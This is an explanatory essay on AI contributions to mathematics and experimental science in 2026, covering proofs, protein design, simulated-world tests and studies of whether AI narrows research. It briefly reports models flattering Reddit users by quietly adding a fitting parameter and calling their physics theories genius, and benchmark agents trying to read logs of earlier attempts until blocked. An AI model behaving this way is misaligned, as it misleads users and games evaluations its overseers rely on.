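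Anthropic's paper has 92 references, which suggests that it draws on a good deal of known mathematics. Several concern tensors, arrays of numbers in three or more dimensions, and others concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In one of the references, from 2024, Björklund and Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the hardness of a problem called set cover can't both be true, so people had already connected tensors with claims of hardness. Two companies' models also refuted ETH at about the same time, apparently independently, which suggests that much of what they needed was in the literature.

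### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that physicists now use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using well-tested approximations and simulations. According to 4 gravitons' physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), mathematicians also wanted axioms and a proof that a quantum theory of this type satisfies them, which people had achieved only for simpler theories. Such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

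On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the version of the theory without matter particles exists in four dimensions. A proof verifier can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, and that was a difficulty here. The blog describes a field full of competing assumptions and objections to them, and its author had expected the problem to be partly social, because people would have to be persuaded that a particular approach was good enough. Collins's argument that a community decides what counts as a result applies better here than to most of mathematics.

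OpenAI took the proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory. Gross formed a committee with Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a leading figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the physics institute where Gross works, says the group's purpose is to interpret the result.

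The committee accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that the proof relies on earlier human work without properly crediting it. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes the model harder to judge. Only a few specialists can tell the borrowed ideas from the model's own, and readers who don't know the earlier work will credit the model with both.

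When the blog 4 gravitons discussed the proof in early November, OpenAI had revealed little about how it was obtained, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's staff contributed. The post also suggests that few people had worked on the problem because it looked too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. With AI, somebody can attempt such a problem without first spending years becoming a specialist. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were also attempting it with AI and posted their unfinished work online. According to OpenAI's timeline, its result came first.

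### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. One simple method considers the links from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one unless it joins two towns that the chosen links already connect. Sorting the links takes most of the time, and the sorting time grows somewhat faster than the number of links.

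Researchers had long wanted a method that finds a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the number of links in the network. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a randomized one in the 1990s. Whether a method without randomness could be as fast remained open until November 23, 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that three people wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released that month. The three said they had verified, simplified and clarified its argument.

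This is better evidence of what a model might do for a researcher on an ordinary day than the results from inside the companies. Other people can use the same model, and mathematicians who credit it with their main ideas are unlikely to be exaggerating its share. However, they checked the proof by reading it themselves, and they don't say in the quoted passage how many attempts the model needed. Aaronson considers this way of working standard by now. He thinks an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs would have been a top result of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

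### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers seem to occur irregularly, but a formula estimates how many lie below any number x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis, from 1859, is Bernhard Riemann's conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which its value is zero) lie on a single line.

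Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when a staff member asked it to try. However, it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, building on decades of research by mathematicians. In October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a weaker bound on the zeros than the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

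On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. According to the summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting, then steered the search towards another where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since his student days, gave far more direction than Anthropic reports for the 3-SAT algorithm. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

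The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the announcement, two organisations that develop Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof. Someone still had to confirm that the formal theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) had called for this check in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). People can be sure that the theorem is true, but until they extract the argument, they can't say with confidence how much of the proof is new. They have begun trying to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a talk about it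 at Cambridge on December 1.

### Elliptic curves and scaled-up search

A model can also help set mathematical records using a known method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate essentially all the others, and this curve has rank 1.

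Curves of high rank are very hard to find. Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006.

These curves are new, and a program can check that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent. But the central idea was twenty years old, and the advance came from searching further with it. Mathematicians would also like to know whether ranks have an upper limit. This technique can't answer that question by itself, because no number of record-breaking curves can show that there is no limit.

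### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Some of the autumn's results contradicted what experts believed, which is relevant to whether training favours conventional answers. The clearest example, from OpenAI's October release, is an algorithm for multiplying very large whole numbers.

*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains that fast multiplication usually starts by leaving all the carrying until the end. To multiply 1234 by 5678, one first adds the digit products in each column, which gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying then turns these sums into 7,006,652. Computing the sums directly takes about n² products for n-digit numbers. The fast Fourier transform avoids this direct computation by re-encoding both lists of digits so that multiplying them entry by entry and reversing the encoding gives the same sums.

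For numbers of n bits, the transform handles about n/log n entries of about log n bits each, or n bits in all. It passes over them about log n times, so n log n steps is a natural target. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reached this target, and most experts believed nobody could do better. OpenAI's model found a method that takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a small positive constant. For large enough numbers, this is less work than log n full passes over the data.

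Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers the new bound plausible and credits the model with "brilliant ideas". He notes that most of the other remarkable results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", and that this one wasn't supposed to be. Like the ETH algorithm, the method is useless at practical sizes, as are most algorithms that AI has recently discovered, according to Vitalik.

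Models would have been unlikely to find such results if training had given them an overwhelming preference for accepted answers. This agrees with the theory of the training objective, in which the reward for a correct answer can outweigh a very large initial preference for a conventional one. The results are weaker evidence about what a model would propose unprompted, because a developer may have asked for a disproof, or run attempts in both directions and kept whichever succeeded.

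A model can also reach an unconventional conclusion with conventional tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model that refuted the Erdős conjecture in May used known mathematics in an area where nobody seems to have applied it before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. His statement is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI would have gained from a bolder claim. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggested that people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to look for a counterexample.

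Zahavy could count all these proofs as deduction, because people had fixed the axioms beforehand. The proofs would then not contradict his claim about new axioms, but calling them deduction understates what finding a proof involves. The rules of mathematics allow an enormous number of steps, and choosing a useful construction from another field is much of what mathematicians mean by having an idea.

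Fortnow expects models to reach a limit at P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He thinks the answer is no, and that a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails on some problem. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that nobody has a good approach to such a proof, and compares using language models on it to asking many cavemen to reach the moon. He thinks none of the results in OpenAI's October release brought a solution closer.

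A reader replied below the post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The reader also pointed to the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, where people eventually proved that no better arrangement exists. Fortnow's own record is also a reason for caution. In 2022 he wrote that software able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was still a long way off, and less than five years later models were finding the proofs themselves. He now says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

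Other mathematicians object to measuring progress by solved problems. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026 (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. The Riemann proof, two months later, is an extreme example of a solution that has so far brought people little understanding.

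Human proofs can have the same fault. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. People can sometimes extract the idea much sooner, as the short proofs that followed the refutation of ETH show.

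### Failures and the choice of problems

Published successes don't show how often models fail, so someone with an open problem can't use them to estimate how likely a model is to solve it. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If the 372 solved problems were all its successes, it failed on more than 3,300 others. The success rate doesn't show how many attempts the model made at each problem or how OpenAI chose the problems.

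Some researchers do count the failures. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one result with a few months' work, so much of the gain came from covering many fields at once. Reports of failure also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis only about three months before a proof was announced.

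People had also stated all these problems precisely before any model tried them, which for some problems had taken a great deal of work. Impagliazzo and Paturi had to formulate ETH before anyone could refute it, and other researchers then showed why it mattered. None of these cases shows a model deciding, without such preparation, which question was worth asking. Kagan-Kans writes that the biggest questions in theoretical physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them.

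The models also had a large literature to learn from and usually a proof verifier to reject mistakes. Success with 3-SAT is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on a question like the microbiologist's, where there are few papers and no quick way to check an answer.

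## Results in sciences that need experiments

A program can check a proof, but finding out what an enzyme does or how well a new material conducts electricity requires an experiment. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) observes that most AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Slow checking may explain why there have been fewer in experimental sciences. Other possible reasons are that much of what laboratory scientists know never reaches the text that models learn from, and that preference training may steer models towards familiar hypotheses.

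### What counts as a complete discovery

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) count a discovery as autonomous only if the system chooses a problem worth pursuing, forms and revises hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and communicates the results, all without meaningful human involvement. If people still do part of this, such as stating the problem or running the instruments, they call the system a co-scientist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not meet this standard because people had stated its problem decades earlier and already had a clear way to score the answers.

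Many human scientists would not meet this standard either, since they get problems from their supervisors and rely on technicians. The standard is more useful as a list of jobs, because a reader can ask who did each job for any reported result.

### A repeat pattern in the DNA of viruses

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude, in a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

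*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

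The hypothesis came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It worked out how many repeats there were, checked for the same pattern in known systems and for earlier papers on it, then reported the find. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. An expert reading the sequences might notice them but can't read billions.

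The agents had found a group made up of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named the group ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of repeats stores guides that lead proteins to matching viral DNA. But ART has none of the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

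Human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the virus's host produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the row of repeats. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This is good evidence that the repeats have a function, but the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

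A biologist at the University of Copenhagen then disputed the claim that the discovery was Claude's. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The agents may have had a head start if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on those conversations. Otherwise, they independently found something that people already knew but had apparently not published. Yoon and colleagues point to session transcripts in which the agent works from the DNA itself, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence of how the agent spotted the pattern, but it can't rule out that earlier exposure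 made the agent more likely to consider the pattern important.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an MIT Technology Review article, points out that the agents found a new pattern around a known enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. It also describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. But 张 reports that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, reviewed the material, called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology and thought the repeats deserved further study.

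In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman reject the view that a discoverer must have capacities such as self-reflection. If they are right, it doesn't matter much whether Claude understood what it saw. The biologists' objection still stands, because the main gap in knowledge is what ART does, and that is still unknown. Of the jobs Bisht and colleagues list, people handled choosing the problem and doing the experiments, and the agents handled forming the hypothesis.

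That is still relevant to whether training favours conventional answers, because the agent reported an oddity nobody had asked it to look for. But it didn't have to give up an accepted idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. Noticing something unexpected may be much easier for a model than revising its own explanation when the evidence refutes it.

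### Proteins designed to bind a target

Protein design has a clearer test, because a laboratory can make hundreds of designs and measure which ones attach to their target. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so designers look for new proteins, called binders, that attach firmly to a chosen target.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of Claude's designs. 354 of them (27%) bound to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate in such projects at 10% to 15%. Claude's rate varied widely between targets. On a protein called RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier competition. On maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, laboratory tests confirmed binding for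 none of the 90 designs.

Claude relied on specialised models to generate the structures and predict how they would fold, so these rates measure the combined system's performance, not Claude's alone. Claude chose where on each target to aim, ran these programs in different combinations and selected the designs for laboratory testing. Anthropic's staff gave no scientific guidance after the opening prompt, but that prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. The laboratory results arrived only after Claude had finished, so during the search it used the folding programs as a fast substitute for laboratory tests.

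Most of the binders that people design by computer are bundles of coils, because flat sheets are harder to get right. Only 15 of Claude's 354 binders were at least 20% sheet. This could reflect a preference for convention, but it could also be due to the specialised programs or to coils working more often.

### Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

If slow experiments are the main obstacle, models should do well when experiments are fast and cheap. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe a test of this at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. They invented five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments for investigating them.

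A system called Albert ran each language model in several roles. In one, the model proposed competing hypotheses; in another, it chose which to test; and in a third, it carried out the experiment. The cycle repeated until the model, in its role of choosing experiments, judged the theory complete or 24 hours had passed.

In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds included rules that no tested model found. The scoring was generous, since Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalise false rules. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models were out of date by late 2026.

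Speed was therefore not enough. One likely reason is that an instrument can contradict a proposed rule but can't show that another rule is missing. Proof verifiers don't have this problem, because the theorem specifies in advance what the proof has to establish. Knowledge of Earth's physical laws may also have misled the models, as Rowstron and Chadha intended. They keep the rules secret so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't tell whether the models missed the strangest ones. Running the same models in a world with familiar laws would help show whether Earth's laws misled them.

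In another test, the models had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, using noisy measurements. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. If each experiment took a week in a real laboratory, the difference would add more than two years. The Gemini models often wrote large search programs that ran out of time. Writing code also led to worse results when a model used up its budget on debugging or relied on a lucky measurement. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, until the researchers blocked access.

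### Quantum gravity

Physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. They have neither a proof verifier nor a feasible experiment that could settle the matter. In *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* ("AI has just 'conquered' mathematics. Will physicists be next?"), 任平生 (2026) writes that observing gravity's quantum effects directly would take a machine about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. With magnets of the same strength, a collider's radius grows in proportion to the energy of its particles. The existing ring has a radius of about 4.3 kilometres, so the new one's would be roughly 450 light years. Physicists have proposed indirect tests, but these have found nothing useful so far.

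A candidate theory of quantum gravity must not contradict itself, and it must agree with relativity and quantum mechanics wherever experiments have confirmed them. Many different theories might meet both conditions and predict the same result for every feasible experiment, disagreeing only at energies that nobody can reach. By the usual estimate, gravity's quantum effects grow with the square of the energy, so at the most powerful existing collider they would be about 10³⁰ times weaker than at the energy where they become strong. A proof verifier could confirm that each theory follows from its axioms, but it couldn't determine which axioms describe nature. String theory, the most popular candidate, by itself allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes.

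Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, makes a similar point in 任平生's article. Nobody can use Lean to certify that a theory of quantum gravity is correct. Most of the work in the field is deciding what to calculate, and he may be 95% done by the time he can start calculating.

In a paper posted on November 25, 2026, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI proposed a way to build a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He credited several calculations and proofs to months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens. Critics replied that he had postponed or assumed the hardest steps, including the proof that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity. Without a checker, experts have to argue over these objections one by one. They may well settle whether the steps are sound, but that wouldn't show that the theory is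 true.

Without a checker, a model's approval is also weak evidence that an idea is right. 任平生 describes users of a Reddit forum who had their own physics ideas and asked models to test them. The models quietly added an adjustable number that made the theory fit the data suspiciously well, then called the theory a work of genius.

Some physicists are much more optimistic, and one expects AI to be taking most of the creative steps by the summer of 2027. But better ideas wouldn't make the missing experiment possible. People have also failed to settle this question for decades, so the lack of an accepted theory from AI is not evidence that training has made models too conventional.

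### Whether the checker explains the pattern

Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous discovery faces greater obstacles when it takes more time and resources to find out that an answer is wrong. Their main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A computer simulation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the measurements. The table compares this with the other cases.

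| Task | What tests an answer | Time needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Proof verifier | Often seconds | Famous problems solved |
| Finding the rules of a simulated world | Simulated instruments | At most a day per attempt | Some rules found, others missed |
| Designing a protein binder | Binding test | Weeks | Binders for most targets |
| Finding a better battery material | Making and measuring it | Months | Few candidates tested |
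| Explaining what ART does | Further laboratory work | Unknown | No answer yet |
| Finding a theory of quantum gravity | No feasible test | No limit | No accepted theory |

The order fits the idea fairly well, except for the simulated worlds. But part of the pattern may arise because successes take longer to confirm in some fields than in others. If a model proposed a proof and an excellent battery material on the same day, mathematicians could confirm the proof while chemists were still making the material. Some correct hypotheses may still be untested. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that models now generate far more hypotheses than scientists can reliably test.

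A shortage of text explains these cases less well. Physicists have written a great deal about quantum gravity, while the agents that found ART were looking at DNA that hardly anyone had described. Missing knowledge can still matter. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did. It was not a language model, and the experiment didn't test a version trained without the failures. Slow experiments also leave fewer results to learn from, so the two explanations overlap.

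Preference training can't by itself explain why the same kinds of model succeed in one field and not in another. Bisht and colleagues had 12 models from four companies suggest hypotheses that extended each of 102 papers. On the materials papers, the effective number of distinct ideas was 2.9 when all ten hypotheses came from one model, and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. This small increase could reflect preference training, but shared training text and a shared topic could also explain it. The theory of the training objective predicts that a bias towards familiar answers matters most where merit is hard to judge, so the bias would have worse effects where there is no way to check answers.

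The best comparison comes from within research on gravity, where the literature and the models are much the same. Kagan-Kans reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a physicist's doctoral thesis, which had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. According to 任平生, the thesis was on quantum gravity, and Claude also found mistakes in it that didn't affect the conclusion. On November 17, Anthropic announced that Claude had solved two open problems about black holes in simplified universes. One needed a calculation that physicists had set out in 2003 but never finished, and copies of Claude computed every step independently and compared their answers. The other asked how heavy the lightest black hole can be in a universe with two dimensions of space, and Lean confirmed the proof. Models therefore do well on gravity when someone can check the result. But people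 had also stated these problems precisely, which they haven't managed for quantum gravity as a whole, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having no way to check results from the effect of having no clear question.

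## The range of research questions when models are used at scale

Most researchers who ask a model what to test next want the suggestion most likely to work. If thousands of them ask similar models similar questions, researchers across a whole field may test the same few ideas, even though each received good advice.

### How good advice can narrow a field

Suppose, with new invented figures, that ten laboratories study how the soil bacterium survives drought. Each can test only one of ten possible mechanisms, and exactly one mechanism is right. The protective sugar has a 30% chance of being right, and the others have chances of 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3%. The experiments are difficult, so a laboratory that tests the right mechanism detects it only half the time.

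| How the laboratories choose | Average chance that a given laboratory finds the answer | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| All ten test the sugar | 15% | 30% |
| Each tests a different mechanism | 5% | 50% |
| Each follows one reply from a model that names every mechanism as often as it is likely to be right | 8% | 50% |
| Three test the sugar, two test the next most likely mechanism, and five test one each of the next five | 8% | 59% |

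The sugar is the best choice for a laboratory working alone, so a model that recommends it to all ten gives each the best advice available. But the field then has only a 30% chance of finding the answer, because nobody tests anything else. The field does best when a few laboratories repeat the tests most likely to succeed, in case one laboratory misses the effect, and the rest spread out. Even without coordination, the field has a 50% chance if the model's replies are as varied as the evidence warrants. If the model has lost this variety and nearly always names the sugar, the chance falls back towards 30%.

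Competition for credit should limit the crowding, but only if laboratories know what the others are testing. If all ten test the sugar and only the first to detect it gets the credit, each has a 3% chance of the credit. A laboratory that switched to the second mechanism would have a 7.5% chance. But people who consult a model don't see what it recommended to everyone else. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since different companies' models often give similar answers.

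### AI use in 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of whether AI narrows research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it.

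To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, to classify papers by title and abstract. Its training examples were papers from AI journals and conferences and a random sample of other papers. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. Because so few papers use AI, wrongly flagging just 0.2% of the others would mean that about a quarter of the identified papers didn't use AI. But such mistakes would make the AI and non-AI groups look more alike, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

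Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

As a group, though, the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers that represents its subject. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, found the centre of each group and measured the distance from that centre to the group's farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

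The abstract describes this as a 4.63% shrinkage in the "collective volume of scientific topics studied", but the figure compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI, and it isn't a count of topics. It also depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample. However, AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread. They covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

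The study's other main figure is a 22% reduction in engagement, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Ten papers citing the same earlier paper form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs were linked by a citation when the earlier paper didn't use AI, about seven would be linked when it did. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers gather around popular AI papers without building on one another's work. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers. A geologist and a cardiologist who use the same image-recognition method would both cite its source but have no reason to cite each other, so some of the 22% may come from methods spreading between subjects.

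### Whether AI caused the difference

Papers that use AI could be more alike simply because they share a method. Their abstracts use the same technical vocabulary, which makes them look more similar on this kind of measure. Papers that all used electron microscopes might also be more alike than a random sample of papers. Comparing AI with another widely used method would help to separate the effect of AI itself from the effect of sharing a method.

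Scientists also choose where to use AI. Of the possible reasons Hao and colleagues examined, the amount of available data seemed to matter most, while a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to AI use. Scientists may therefore have used AI more on topics that were already narrow but rich in data, without AI narrowing anyone's work. Even if AI did narrow individual work, the range of a whole field shrinks only if AI papers replace other work instead of adding to it.

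The career gains have a similar problem. In that part of the study, a scientist counted as an AI user after publishing one AI paper. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have about a 40% chance of counting as one, and a scientist with five papers about a 5% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. The gains in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely to account for all of them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause and effect.

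Most of the study period also came before chat models, since the data end in March 2025, little more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The most common methods were image-recognition networks and older statistical techniques, which don't go through preference training. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about typicality bias. Results from 2023 onwards were similar, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. A scientist who got a hypothesis from a chat model and tested it by ordinary means would usually count as a non-user, because the abstract wouldn't mention the model. Bao and colleagues found fewer null statements after ChatGPT's release in a study of 39 million papers, but they couldn't identify the users either.

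AI can also widen the range of research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins, basic research on proteins with no previous structural information grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have found no such shift in early drug development so far. AlphaFold isn't a language model, but its effect fits the explanation based on data, because scientists moved to neglected proteins once it supplied the missing structures.

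### A community of 936 agents

Studies of agents show more directly what models do when they run research projects themselves. *A Society of AI Scientists*, released by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in November 2026, followed 936 agents that 35 human laboratories ran for up to twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people chose the research topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. In total, the agents wrote 936 studies, most of them about experiments on small open language models.

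As one of two ways to measure novelty, the researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 of the agents' studies and matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without author information. The agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher for rigour and 2.1 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence, while the human papers scored 0.4 higher for novelty and 0.3 higher for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

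The gap was much larger when the researchers looked for new concepts in one subject, continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and didn't propose a solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts.

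That comparison is unfair to the agents, because conference reviewers had already rejected many human papers and tend to favour new methods. The comparison with preprints avoids this problem but relies on LLM judges. In a separate test in the same project, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check using text with scrambled words. Bao and colleagues also found that LLM judges rated models' hypotheses as more novel than scientists' hypotheses, so the judges in the preprint comparison may have understated the human lead. The agents were probably less inventive than people working on the same subject, but neither figure is a good estimate of how much less.

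The agents readily reported negative results, although models rarely predict them. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and negative results were as likely to be cited as positive ones once both earned the same credit. This suggests that incentives can change what agents report. However, the agents interpreted null results poorly. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect.

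In controlled trials, the agents that could see one another's scores also converged on an early leader instead of exploring. A laboratory competing for credit might try something different if it knew what others were doing.

### Instructions to persist and to be different

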